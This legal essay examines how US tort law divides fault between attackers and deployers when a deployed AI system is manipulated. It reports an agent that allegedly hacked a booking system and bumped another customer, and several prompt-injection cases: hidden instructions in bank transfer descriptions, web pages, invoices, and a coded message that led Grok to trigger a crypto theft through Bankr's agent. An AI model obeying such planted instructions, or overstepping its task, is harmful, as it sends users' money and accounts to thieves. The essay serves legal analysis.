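# Dividing fault between attackers and deployers when an AI system's weakness to manipulation was already known

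## What happens when an outsider manipulates a deployed AI system, and who could be held responsible?

Outsiders can sometimes make an AI system harm the people it serves by writing a message that the system follows as an instruction. The system may then send away money, hand over an account or give out private information. If the victim sues, a court has to decide who must pay under tort law, the rules on compensation for civil wrongs. The attacker is the obvious person to hold liable but has often disappeared, while the organisation that deployed the system is easy to find and may have known about the weakness for months.

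Few courts have decided such a case about AI. The general rules on negligence and shared fault are settled, at least in outline, but applying them to a manipulated AI system mostly means drawing analogies with older disputes, such as those over a landlord who left a lock broken in a building that burglars had already broken into. The relevant law is mainly US state law, and the states differ on several of the most important points.

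Nearly every version of the problem involves four parties. The attacker deliberately manipulates the system. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use, and the developer is the organisation that trains the underlying model. A company that offers its own model to the public is both deployer and developer. The victim is whoever bears the loss, who may be a customer of the deployer or a stranger to everyone involved. Real cases can involve more parties, and Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* adds the cloud provider that hosts the model and the user who gave it a task. The same article mentions an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else. No outsider was involved, so the companies and the user could not blame an attacker, as they could if someone had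 manipulated the agent.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) compares language models that produce content on request to copilots, and agents that plan and act with little supervision to autopilots. When an attacker manipulates a chatbot that only writes text, someone usually has to act on the text before anyone gets hurt, whereas a manipulated agent with access to a bank account can do the harm by itself in seconds.

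### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is an attack that places instructions in material an AI system reads, so that the system obeys the attacker. It works because a language model receives its operator's rules, its user's request and any documents it has fetched as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from information. The security firm Blue41 demonstrated the problem on the AI assistant of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) explains that anyone who sends money to a customer also writes the description attached to the transfer. The testers sent two cents with a carefully written description. When the customer later did nothing more than ask for a list of recent transactions, the assistant read the description, and could take it for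 an instruction and show the customer a convincing phishing message. Criminals use the method too. The security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency, according to *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026).

A jailbreak is a user's own input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. In *Prompt Injection*, an article for the law firm Foley & Lardner, Millendorf (2026) compares models to gullible children who fall for flattery and false urgency, and points out that testers face a nearly unlimited range of possible inputs. Like many writers, Millendorf uses "prompt injection" for both jailbreaks and attacks that plant text in material the model reads, but the distinction has some legal significance. A jailbreaker is the deployer's own user, has probably accepted its terms of service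 and may have left an account name. Someone who plants text in an email or a web page may have had no dealings with the deployer, and the user is then innocent and quite possibly the victim.

### Two incidents from 2026

In March 2026 Meta launched an AI support assistant to help people regain access to locked Instagram accounts. From about 17 April, attackers took over other people's accounts by asking the assistant to send password-reset links to the attackers' own email addresses, which it did. Meta notified at least 20,225 people, according to a company filing with Maine's attorney general reported in Whittaker's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026). The method failed on accounts with two-factor authentication, a second login check besides the password. Thieves sold many of the stolen accounts on dark web marketplaces, according to press coverage collected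 in Tech Times' *Meta AI Support Breach* (2026).

Whittaker writes that hackers tricked the chatbot, but Meta says in its letter that the assistant worked as intended and blames a bug in separate code that should have compared the address with the one on file. If Meta is right, the case is closer to an ordinary software defect, reached through a chatbot, than to the manipulation of an AI system. When Meta learned of the flaw is also open to argument. Meta says it discovered the flaw on 31 May. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, reports that 404 Media reviewed Telegram messages suggesting that the weakness had existed for several months. But messages between hackers don't prove what Meta knew. A victim who wanted to rely on earlier knowledge would need evidence that complaints had reached the company, or that any sensible test would have found the flaw.

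The theft from a cryptocurrency wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, is a clearer example of manipulation. Bankr runs an AI agent that carries out cryptocurrency transactions on instructions posted on the social network X, and it automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. In May 2026 an attacker sent Grok a coded message that led it to post a transfer instruction, and Bankr's agent sent the attacker three billion tokens of a currency called DRB. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* values the tokens at up to $174,000. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), a machine-written entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents, attributes the loss to the way the AI interpreted its input and finds no flaw in the underlying contract code.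 About 80% of the money was returned, though a group of token holders says this happened only after they had identified the attacker. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* points out, as a claimant's lawyer would, that the recovery depended on people coordinating after the transfer, whereas a limit on transfers could have taken effect before it.

The episode is relevant to the question of knowledge because Bankr's founder said an earlier version of the agent had ignored replies from Grok, to stop one AI system from passing a malicious instruction to another. Bankr lost this safeguard when it rewrote its software. So somebody at the company had foreseen this kind of attack and built a defence, and the company then shipped a version without it. On 19 May Bankr announced that an attacker had got into 14 more wallets, and MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks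 Down System* quotes the founder of a security firm who thought the trust between Grok and Bankr's agent was again the likely way in. If that is correct, Bankr had had about two weeks' further warning. It promised to reimburse all the lost funds, but this was a business decision and does not show whether a court would have made it pay.

### The accounting firm

Meta denies that its assistant malfunctioned, and it is hard to say who owned the money in the Grok wallet, since nobody at xAI administered the wallet. Because of these uncertainties, a hypothetical case is easier to reason about.

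An accounting firm uses an AI agent that reads its email and can pay invoices. The agent follows instructions hidden from human readers in an email and sends $1,000,000 of a client's money to a thief, who is never found. The client was not careless. The firm knew from earlier warnings that such attacks sometimes succeed.

The sum is large, but the method is close to what criminals already attempt. Ordinary invoice fraud, aimed at human staff, is already carried out on a large scale. Microsoft (2026) describes one campaign of more than a million emails that impersonated chief executives and asked accounts departments for payments of nearly $50,000. On 22 October 2026, the email-security company Sublime Security observed a campaign that added hidden text for AI agents to fake invoices of around $88,000. The visible text was aimed at the financial controller, while the hidden text instructed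 any agent reading the mailbox to forward the invoice towards the accounts-payable queue. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, reports no loss from the campaign. Sublime Security tested the message on several models. Some did not mention the hidden text, some repeated it in a summary, and some recognised the attack and advised reporting it.

### Negligence

The client would most likely sue the firm for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person would take. The alternative is strict liability, under which a defendant pays for the harm however careful it was. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that if US courts regard AI as socially useful, they are unlikely to impose strict liability on its makers under current law. Millendorf is less sure which body of law would govern a failure to test for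 these attacks, and names negligence, product liability and statutes that do not exist yet as possibilities. The client could also sue for breach of contract, depending on what the two had agreed.

Under settled law, a claimant must prove four elements to win in negligence: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, the defendant breached that duty by acting with less than reasonable care, the breach caused the harm, and the harm was real damage of a kind that courts compensate.

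A duty of care is easy to establish against the accounting firm but could be hard to establish against other deployers. Courts readily find a duty to avoid physically injuring people, but many are much more reluctant when the loss is only financial, unless the parties had a special relationship. An accountant who handles a client's money has such a relationship with the client. A stranger who lost money because someone else's AI agent misbehaved would find it harder to establish a duty.

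Breach is where the warnings first count. Judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner is careless if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

$$B < P \times L$$

Suppose the firm should have expected a 1% chance each year of losing $1,000,000 in this way, which is an expected loss of $10,000 a year. Trent recommends that firms have a person control the release of payments and verify any change of bank details by telephone. If such calls cost $4,000 a year in staff time and would have stopped the theft, the firm was careless not to require them. (The figures are invented, and juries seldom do the sum so explicitly.) A firm that had never heard of prompt injection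 could argue that it had reason to expect a P close to zero, but a firm that had been warned could not. Still, a warned firm is not necessarily in breach. If it required the calls and lost the money through a route that no affordable precaution would have closed, it may well have taken reasonable care.

Breach is harder to prove when there is no agreement on good practice, and Calo notes that norms for reasonable AI safety are still forming. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact alone, without examining the software. That could help claimants, but the inference seems weaker when there is an attacker, because a determined criminal can sometimes defeat a careful deployer, whereas a car does not normally run a red light unless something is wrong with it.

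Causation has two parts. The client must show that the loss would not have happened but for the firm's carelessness, which the telephone call establishes. The loss must also fall within the range of harms for which a careless person can fairly be held responsible, and here the firm will argue that the thief's crime, not its own conduct, was the true cause. Finally, the client must prove damage, which here is the lost million dollars. Blue41's two-cent transfer exposed a weakness at bunq, but the test gave no customer a negligence claim because it cost no customer anything.

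### The thief's wrong, and the division of fault

The thief has committed an intentional tort, a civil wrong done on purpose, such as fraud, theft or assault. The client can win against the thief by proving that the thief meant to take the money, without proving anything about reasonable precautions. Courts also treat a result as intended when the defendant knew it was substantially certain to follow. On ordinary principles, that rule does not apply to the firm, because the firm knew only that an attack might succeed some day. Running a known risk is negligence or, in a bad enough case, recklessness.

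That leaves two different kinds of wrongdoer and one loss. Under comparative fault, a court gives each responsible person a percentage of the fault, and the percentages add up to 100. The approach began as a way to deal with careless victims. At common law, a victim who was even slightly at fault recovered nothing. Nearly all US states now reduce the victim's damages in proportion to their share of the fault instead, though many still bar recovery if that share passes about half. Meta could try to use this rule against Instagram users who had left two-factor authentication off. Courts now also divide fault among defendants this way, and AI developers may receive a share. Lior thinks the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to carry the main responsibility, with a share for companies that host or deploy the models when their choices contributed to the harm. No court has adopted this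 proposal as a rule.

Whether the accounting firm is liable, what percentage of the fault is its own, and how much it must pay are separate questions, though easily confused. A judge usually decides whether the firm had a duty, and a jury usually decides whether it was careless and what its percentage is. State statutes largely determine how much a firm with a given percentage must pay. The firm's prior knowledge directly affects liability, because it makes the theft foreseeable, and the percentage, because ignoring a warning looks worse than missing a danger. It generally has no separate effect on the payment rule.

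Suppose a jury finds the firm negligent and assigns 30% of the fault to the firm and 70% to the thief, whom nobody can find. In a state with several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage, so the client gets $300,000 from the firm and loses the rest. In a state with joint and several liability, the victim may collect everything from any one liable defendant, so the firm pays the full $1,000,000 and has a right to recover $700,000 from the thief.

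## Does the attacker's crime relieve the deployer of liability?

The accounting firm will probably argue that the theft was a superseding cause, a later act that relieves an earlier careless party of liability. If a court accepts the argument, the client recovers nothing from the firm and the jury never assigns percentages of fault.

American courts once accepted almost automatically the defence that someone else's later, deliberate crime relieved a defendant of liability. It is now settled law that most courts reject this defence when the crime was the danger the defendant should have guarded against. Many deployers will have a better defence, that they owed the particular victim no duty of care.

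### When a crime breaks the chain

*Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge & Railroad* (1910) illustrates the older view. A tank car derailed in Louisville and gasoline ran into the street. A man named Duerr struck a match, and the explosion injured Watson. Duerr said he was lighting a cigar, but other evidence suggested that he meant to start a fire. Kentucky's highest court held that the railroad could be liable if Duerr had merely been careless but not if he had acted maliciously, because a railroad did not have to anticipate crimes.

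The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, publishes summaries of state law called Restatements. They are not binding, but courts often adopt them. Section 448 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) starts from the old position that a third person's intentional tort or crime is a superseding cause, even if the defendant's carelessness gave that person the opportunity. This does not apply if the defendant realised, or should have realised, that such an opportunity might arise and that somebody might take it. Under Section 449, if the likelihood of the third person's act is one of the hazards that make the defendant careless, the act does not prevent the defendant from being liable, even if it is criminal.

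A jeweller's repair shop that leaves its door unlocked overnight illustrates the reasoning behind § 449. Only the risk of theft makes this careless towards the customers whose rings are inside. If every theft broke the chain of causation, the shop would have a duty to lock up but would never have to pay for failing to.

The *Restatement (Third)* on physical and emotional harm (2010) drops the special treatment of crime. Under § 34, when an independent act also contributes to the harm, the defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its own conduct wrongful. A court or jury lists those risks and then checks whether the harm resulted from one of them. Goldberg and Zipursky, in *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (2009), illustrate the limit with a badly made car that stalls on a railway line. The train's engineer has time to stop but runs the driver over out of malice.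 The manufacturer is not liable for the death under § 34, because the risk of an engineer deliberately killing the driver is not among the risks that make it wrongful to build a car that stalls. The manufacturer could be liable if the engineer had simply been slow to brake.

Two other sections extend this test. Under § 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably combines with or permits someone else's misconduct. Section 37 removes the ordinary duty of care only from people whose conduct created no risk, and even they may owe a duty because of a special relationship.

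Goldberg and Zipursky object that the three sections describe the law as the drafters would like it to be. They argue that the drafters have turned "negligent enabling" of another person's wrong into ordinary negligence, and have given juries questions that judges often decide. Under the sections, they say, a fertiliser manufacturer that knew terrorists could make bombs from its product would face claims from every bombing victim. A woman who met a date at a bar where her violent ex-boyfriend sometimes drank could be liable if he beat the date. Courts have dismissed claims on similar facts. Goldberg and Zipursky accept that courts sometimes hold the earlier wrongdoer liable, but on narrower grounds than the foreseeability of a crime.

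The criticism is a fair description of the cases, but it matters less for the accounting firm than for most deployers. The firm had agreed to look after the client's affairs, and courts have long treated such an undertaking as a reason for liability.

English law generally does not require people to protect others from a third party's deliberate wrongdoing, but there are exceptions. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), a Scottish appeal that English courts follow, vandals started a fire in an empty cinema and it spread to neighbouring buildings. The owner was not liable, largely because it did not know that people had been breaking in and lighting fires. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a client's house left the door unlocked when he went out for wallpaper. He had to pay for the jewellery a thief took, because theft was the risk he should have guarded against.

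### Foreseeable harm without a duty

A company that foresees a crime may still not be liable to the victim. Under the general American rule, nobody has a duty to control third parties to protect strangers. The usual exceptions depend on a special relationship, either with the wrongdoer, as a prison has with its inmates, or with the victim, as a landlord has with tenants. The judge decides whether a duty exists as a matter of policy, and may worry about the number of possible claimants or about making one company liable for everyone else's crimes.

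A separate obstacle is the economic loss rule, under which courts are reluctant to compensate financial loss that does not follow from an injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. If a careless ship's captain closes a bridge, for example, every business on the far bank may lose a day's trade, and courts hesitate to allow so many claims. Courts also tend to hold people who have a contract with each other to the terms they agreed. The accounting firm cannot easily use the rule against its own client.

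Prompt injection often causes financial loss without injuring people or damaging property, so its victims may have no negligence claim against the deployer, no matter how many warnings the deployer ignored. Ramakrishnan calls this gap the "remedial black-hole problem" in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and gives the example of a developer whose careless work leads its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer. Existing negligence law may hold nobody liable for that loss.

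Ramakrishnan proposes that courts fill the gap by giving developers a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be intentional torts or crimes if the agents were legal persons. This duty fits a manipulated agent rather badly, because a human clerk who pays a false invoice after being fooled by a swindler has not committed fraud, and an agent that did the same presumably wouldn't have either. As an alternative, Ramakrishnan proposes a duty based on the clear safety expectations of consumers and third parties. That would fit better, since people expect a payment agent not to obey just anyone who emails it.

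### The stolen Kias and Hyundais

American courts have recently applied these rules to a security weakness in cars that the manufacturers allegedly knew about. Between 2011 and 2022, Kia and Hyundai sold millions of cars in the United States without engine immobilisers, which prevent a car from starting without the right key. In late 2020, teenagers began posting videos that showed how to start these cars with a USB connector, often in under a minute. Thefts rose sharply across the country. The claimants say the companies had praised immobilisers in regulatory filings and knew the consequences of leaving them out. *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents* (Santiago, 2026) reports that immobilisers were standard on the same models in Canada.

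Two of the cases involved bystanders in Ohio. A 15-year-old fleeing the police in a stolen Kia killed Matthew Moshi, and a 16-year-old joyriding in a stolen Hyundai badly injured Donald Strench. The claimants said that an immobiliser cost about $170 a car, and that 96% of other manufacturers' cars had one by 2015, compared with 26% of Kias and Hyundais. A federal court dismissed both claims because of two Ohio Supreme Court decisions, *Ross v. Nutt* (1964) and *Pendrey v. Barnes* (1985), which held that an owner who leaves the key in the ignition is not liable for a thief's bad driving.

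In September 2025 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit revived the design claims by two votes to one. Judge Bloomekatz (2025), in *Moshi et al. v. Kia Motors Am., Inc., et al*, relied on § 449, which Ohio's courts had already adopted, and held that foreseeability depends on who the defendant is. An ordinary owner has no reason to know how often stolen cars crash, but a manufacturer has to be an expert on its product. The federal anti-theft standard of 1968 was based on evidence that 18.2% of stolen cars crashed. A jury could therefore find that crashes after thefts were among the hazards that made the design defective, in which case the thieves' conduct would not break the chain of causation.

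Bloomekatz gave no weight to the viral videos, because they appeared years after the companies had built the cars. The unpredictability of a social media craze didn't help the companies either, since a defendant need not foresee exactly how the harm will happen. An AI deployer is in a weaker position than a carmaker when warnings arrive after release, because it keeps running its system and can change or restrict it at any time. A warning that arrives in March is therefore relevant to whether the deployer acted carefully in April.

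In dissent, Judge Murphy argued that *Ross* and *Pendrey* were not really decided on foreseeability. The *Pendrey* court had seen statistics on stolen cars but set them aside because it did not want to make every careless owner an insurer against thieves. That is a fair reading of *Pendrey*, but the court's concern is less compelling now. As Bloomekatz pointed out, an owner at that time might have had to pay the victim's entire loss under joint and several liability, whereas since 2003 Ohio has allowed courts to divide damages in personal injury cases. Judges who can assign a careless defendant a modest share of the damages have less reason to relieve it of all liability.

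Seventeen cities and towns also sued over the cost of dealing with the thefts. In the Ninth Circuit's *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc* (2025), an unpublished decision that does not set a precedent, the carmakers argued that they had no duty to protect the cities from criminals because they had no special relationship with them. The judges rejected this argument under the law of two states. Wisconsin imposes a duty of ordinary care towards anyone a person's conduct might foreseeably harm. Ohio distinguishes a duty to design a product carefully from a duty to restrain criminals, and the cities were relying on the design duty. *Ohio Law Bars Cities' Negligence Claims Against Hyundai, Kia* (Patti, 2025) reported that the trial court had held days earlier that the state's product liability statute barred these negligence claims, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling may have had little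 practical value for the Ohio cities.

The New York claims were harder to decide because the state's highest court had refused in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001) to hold gun manufacturers liable to the families of people shot with their guns, partly because there could be thousands of claimants and the manufacturers' link to any one crime was remote. In a companion order, *City of Buffalo v. Hyundai Motor America, Inc* (FindLaw), the Ninth Circuit noted that the cases might differ because the cities said the cars were defective, whereas nobody in *Hamilton* said that about the guns. It asked New York's highest court whether the carmakers owed a duty. That court agreed to answer, but the question remains open because the parties settled in April 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which had urged the court not to base a duty on foreseeability alone.

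In these rulings, the judges assumed that the allegations were true and decided only whether the claims could continue, so none found the carmakers at fault. Much of the other litigation has ended in settlements, including one for $145 million with car owners, which the Ninth Circuit upheld in January 2026 (Clough, *9th Circ. Upholds Hyundai, Kia Theft Defect Settlement*, 2026). In December 2025 the companies also agreed with 36 attorneys general to put immobilisers or equivalent technology in future cars and to offer a hardware repair for existing ones (Bloomberg Law, *Kia, Hyundai Reach Settlement With State AGs Over Car Theft Wave*, 2025). One owner's car had been stolen seven times after he received an earlier software fix (OPB, *Hyundai and Kia agree to repair millions of vehicles under a deal*, 2025). In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit revived claims by about 200 insurers against the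 Korean parent companies, but it ruled only on whether those companies could be sued in California, and left part of that question to the trial court.

### Misuse that should create no liability

Ramakrishnan argues that developers should not be liable for some misuse of their AI models. For example, a model might teach programming so well that a novice learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empties it, or make sending email so efficient that a criminal can spread malware to many more computers. In both cases the developer has contributed to a crime it could have foreseen in a general way, but Ramakrishnan thinks it implausible that the developer should be liable merely for releasing the model. Such liability would give developers reason to withhold abilities that most people use harmlessly. They would also struggle to get insurance, because a general-purpose model can be misused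 in so many ways.

Courts can already reach this result under negligence law. The official comments to § 19 allow a judge to rule, on policy grounds, that no duty exists when the defendant's conduct is ordinary and the danger comes from other people's misbehaviour. Car dealers, for instance, do not have to check that their customers hold a valid driving licence. This approach also answers some of Goldberg and Zipursky's more alarming examples, but it gives back to judges much of the power that the drafters wanted juries to have.

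Ramakrishnan does not extend the argument to all misuse, and calls complete immunity for developers indefensible in both law and principle. The article leaves the exact boundary open, but one could draw it using the distinction between the guns and the cars. The programming tutor worked as intended, although its customer was a thief. An agent that sends its user's money to a stranger has failed at its job, and is closer to a car that starts without a key. Jailbreaks can fall on either side. Tricking a chatbot into explaining how to pick locks yields information that may be freely available elsewhere, but tricking a bank's assistant into giving access to another customer's account defeats a safeguard meant to protect that customer.

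### Is the manipulation itself unlawful?

Prompt injection may not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US computer-crime statute. The Act prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person exceeds authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by misusing information they were entitled to obtain. Anyone may send a message to a public chatbot or an email to an accounting firm, and it is debatable whether using persuasive wording amounts to entering an off-limits area. Albert, Penney and Kumar have examined how the Act might apply to these attacks.

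The issue came up in *OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical*, a commercial dispute filed in 2025. OpenEvidence, which runs a medical AI service for doctors, accused a competitor of getting in with someone else's professional credentials and using prompt injection to extract the system's hidden instructions. Unauthorised access would be easier to prove against someone who used another person's credentials than against someone who only typed a manipulative message.

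The uncertainty matters less to the division of fault than it seems, because Sections 448 and 449 apply to intentional torts as well as crimes. A person who takes a million dollars of someone else's money has committed a tort, whatever the computer-crime statute means. The uncertainty could matter more where an attacker only extracts information and breaks no other law. Even then, proving that the attack was a crime does little to help a deployer who should have expected that kind of crime.

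### The accounting firm again

The client should have little difficulty establishing duty, because the firm had a professional relationship with the client and also created a risk when it gave an agent that reads strangers' email the power to make payments. On causation, the telephone call before a payment is required because someone may be trying to steal the money. Skipping the call was careless because of the risk of theft, so under § 449 or § 34 the thief's crime does not relieve the firm of liability. Even under the older wording of § 448, the firm would fall within the exception, because it knew from the warnings that the opportunity existed and that criminals might use it. The same reasoning would count against Bankr, which had once blocked instructions from Grok precisely to prevent this sort of theft.

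The firm might compare itself to the owner in *Pendrey*, because the firm bought its agent from a software company, has no special expertise in AI, and had seen only general reports that attacks sometimes succeed. But the Ohio cases leave room for liability when a defendant has specific knowledge. One court refused to protect a car dealership that had left a drunk and erratic employee among cars with their keys in the ignition, because the dealership knew the state he was in. A warning about this agent's ability to make payments would put the firm in a similar position, though a newspaper article about chatbots in general might not. The firm's case is also weaker than Kia's in one respect, because Moshi's family had to connect a missing part to a theft and then to a crash, whereas the client's loss is the theft itself.

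A different harm could change the answer. Suppose the hidden message makes the agent reveal the client's home address, and the attacker goes there and assaults him. The firm should have expected lost money and leaked files, but it is much less clear that violence was among the risks that made its conduct careless, and a jury could reasonably decide either way. Or suppose the agent forwards the false invoice to another company, which pays it. Many courts would find that the firm owed that company no duty, because the company is a stranger to the firm and its loss is purely financial, even though the firm had the same warnings.

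The firm's knowledge could also help the developer. Murphy noted in *Moshi* that some Ohio decisions excuse a party's earlier carelessness when a "conscious and responsible" third party could or should have removed the hazard. A developer that had told the firm to require human approval for payments could argue that the firm was that third party. The firm has no such argument against its own client, though it can still argue that a thief deserves most of the fault.

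## How do courts set percentages for a careless party and a criminal?

If the client's claim survives the arguments about duty and superseding cause, a jury has to assign percentages of fault to the careless firm and the dishonest thief. The law gives jurors factors to consider but no formula. The best-known list of factors is in § 8 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts: Apportionment of Liability* (2000).

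The first factor in Section 8 is the nature of each person's risky conduct, including any awareness of the risk, indifference to it or intent to cause the harm. The second is the strength of the causal connection between the conduct and the harm. Under the official comments, jurors can also consider how far someone fell below the legal standard, how remote the conduct was from the harm, and whether the harm resembled the risk the conduct created.

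A deployer's knowledge counts mainly as awareness of the risk or indifference to it. Suppose the accounting firm knew about prompt injection only from a newspaper article. Or suppose its software supplier had warned it that the agent could be fooled into paying false invoices, and had recommended telephone calls before payment. Or suppose the firm had tried the attack on its own agent, watched it pay, and decided against the calls because they would annoy clients. The omission and the loss are the same in each case, but a jury applying § 8 could give the firm a larger share as its knowledge grew. The thief's share would then have to fall, even though the thief's conduct was the same.

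What a firm knew can also affect the argument about causation. If its supplier had told it about a precaution that would have stopped the attack, the firm will struggle to persuade jurors that its carelessness made little difference.

Section 8 does not specify how to weigh awareness of a risk against intent to cause harm, so two jurors could both follow it and reach very different percentages. One might think that stealing a million dollars is far worse than any failure to make a telephone call, and give the thief 90%. Another might reason that thieves will always try and that only the firm could have stopped this one, and give the firm 60%.

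### Comparing carelessness with intent

In many states, the law does not allow juries to compare the fault of a careless defendant with that of an intentional wrongdoer. *The End Game of Tort Reform* (Bublick, 2003) found that courts in nearly half the states had recently faced the question and that most refused to allow the comparison. Some relied on the wording of their statutes, while others thought that intent differs from carelessness in kind, or that defendants should not benefit from a wrong they had a duty to prevent. The courts that allowed the comparison thought the difference was one of degree, trusted juries to handle it, and wanted each defendant to bear only a fair share.

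The Nebraska case *Brandon v. County of Richardson* shows how much the division of fault can affect what a careless party pays. Two men raped Teena Brandon, who lived as a man, and threatened to kill Brandon. Brandon reported the rape, but the sheriff made no effort to arrest the men, and they killed Brandon within the week. When Brandon's mother sued the county, the trial court assigned the murderers 85% of the $80,000 award for non-economic loss and deducted another 1% for Brandon's own supposed negligence. The county would have paid $17,360.97, including its share of the economic loss. Nebraska's Supreme Court reversed in 2001 because the state's comparative negligence law did not allow courts to divide fault between careless and intentional wrongdoers.

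Kansas had taken a similar position in *Kansas State Bank v. Specialized Transportation Services* (1991). Its Supreme Court thought it unfair for careless defendants to reduce their fault by blaming an intentional wrong they had a duty to prevent. Tennessee generally divides fault among everyone, but makes an exception when the careless party created a foreseeable risk of the intentional wrong.

Washington also excludes intentional acts from its definition of fault, but with a different result. In *Tegman v. Accident & Medical Investigations* (2003), a man without a law licence had posed as a lawyer and cheated injured clients, while lawyers who worked for him carelessly failed to protect them. The state's Supreme Court held that the trial court must separate the loss caused by intentional conduct from the loss caused by negligence, and that the careless defendants were liable only for the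 latter. A court can do this if, for instance, a thief took half the money before the careless act and half after it. Separating the losses is much harder in the accounting firm's case, because the thief and the missing telephone call both contributed to the loss of every dollar.

Utah lets juries divide fault between a careless party and a criminal. In *Graves v. North Eastern Services* (2015), Matthew Cooper, an employee at a home for people with disabilities, had sexually abused a girl. An earlier employer in the same field had dismissed him for sexually abusive conduct, but the manager who interviewed him apparently never asked about his previous job. The Utah Supreme Court held 3–2 that the company could ask the jury to assign part of the fault to Cooper. Utah's statute defines fault as any breach of duty, act or omission that contributes to an injury, and Justice Lee wrote for the majority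 that "act" must include deliberate acts. Justice Nehring noted in dissent that the statute lists many kinds of fault but doesn't mention intentional torts. He argued that the statute was meant to soften the old rule against careless victims, which had never applied to intentional torts.

Lee had some sympathy for the worry that companies would take less care if they could shift fault to the criminal. But he thought a jury could still assign a large share to a company that had missed several clear chances to prevent an assault. He also noted that Utah already divides fault with people who are grossly negligent or reckless, and thought it would be odd to exclude only intentional conduct. This is a good argument, and it would matter in some AI cases. Someone who jailbreaks a customer-service agent for fun and exposes other customers' records may have been reckless without meaning any harm.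 In a state that compares recklessness but not intent, the deployer could shift part of the fault to this person but none to a professional thief.

State rules often differ more because of how statutes were drafted than because of any considered policy. New York's legislature limited joint and several liability in 1986, when no state had yet compared defendants' carelessness and intent by percentages. In 2002, the state's highest court found little legislative history on whether the statute allowed such comparisons and saw merit in both readings, but it allowed them. Connecticut's Supreme Court had also allowed them in 1998, but the legislature soon overruled it.

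### The "very duty" argument

The main objection to dividing fault with a criminal is that the defendant's duty was to prevent the crime. This objection extends the reasoning of § 449 from liability to percentages. If skipping the telephone call was careless because of the risk of theft, it seems perverse for the accounting firm to use the theft to reduce its share of fault.

Bublick (2008), in *Upside Down*, argues that it is a mistake to divide the same 100% of fault between a careless party and a criminal. The careless party's share may well shrink if the criminal is more wicked, even though that party was no more careful. A defendant may therefore pay least when it has failed to guard against the worst people. Bublick would prefer courts not to compare the two wrongs at all in such cases.

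The Restatement offers a compromise in § 14. A person who is liable for failing to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional tort is also liable for the wrongdoer's percentage. The jury can still assign percentages under the wording of § 14, although Bublick describes it as a rule against apportionment. If the jury gives the firm 30% and the thief 70%, the firm is liable to the client for both shares.

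Section 14 would probably cover the accounting firm, though this is an analogy with cases about landlords and employers. It would not necessarily cover every deployer whose carelessness helped a criminal, because it applies only to a failure to protect against the specific risk of an intentional wrong. Suppose the firm's only mistake was to omit a payment limit meant to catch the agent's own arithmetic errors, and a thief happened to benefit. The firm's duty would then have been to guard against errors, so § 14 would not apply.

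The objection to § 14 is that it restores much of the joint and several liability that legislatures abolished. A court may also find that its state's statute rules out § 14.

### The World Trade Center garage

On 26 February 1993, terrorists drove a van full of explosives into the public car park under the World Trade Center and detonated it. The bomb killed six people and injured about a thousand. The victims sued the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, the public body that owned and ran the buildings.

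The Port Authority had received unusually precise warnings. In 1984, Scotland Yard officials told its executive director that they were appalled to find public parking directly beneath the towers. He set up an Office of Special Planning, which consulted the FBI, the CIA and several other agencies. In a 1985 report, the office described how someone could drive a car containing a time bomb into the public car park and leave by the lift before it exploded. The office recommended closing the car park to the public, and also suggested lesser measures, including guards at the entrances, random vehicle searches and patrols with bomb-sniffing dogs.

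The Port Authority kept the car park open because closing it would lose revenue and inconvenience tenants. It also rejected most of the lesser measures, partly because of their cost. A later consultant estimated that barriers against car bombs would cost $83,000 and reduce the risk of an attack by 40%. In January 1993 the FBI passed on a threat to blow up a major office building in New York, and the Port Authority tightened security for one weekend.

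In October 2005 a jury unanimously found the Port Authority negligent but decided, by four votes to two, that its conduct was not reckless. The jury assigned 68% of the fault to the Port Authority and 32% to the bombers. Newspapers ridiculed the verdict, and the law firm Simpson Thacher later called the split "rather startling".

The Port Authority asked the trial judge, Nicholas Figueroa, to throw out the verdict or reduce its share to at most 20%. It relied on two cases about the New York subway. In *Roseboro v New York City Tr. Auth* (2004), a clerk slept in front of his security monitor while attackers beat a passenger, who fell in front of a train. The jury put 80% of the fault on the transit authority, but the New York Appellate Division ordered a new trial unless the claimant accepted 20%. In *Stevens*, an attacker pushed someone onto the tracks, and the train was travelling at 36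 miles an hour when it could have stopped in time at 25. The appeal court again limited the transit authority's share to 20%, reasoning that the driver's carelessness was far less blameworthy than the attacker's conduct.

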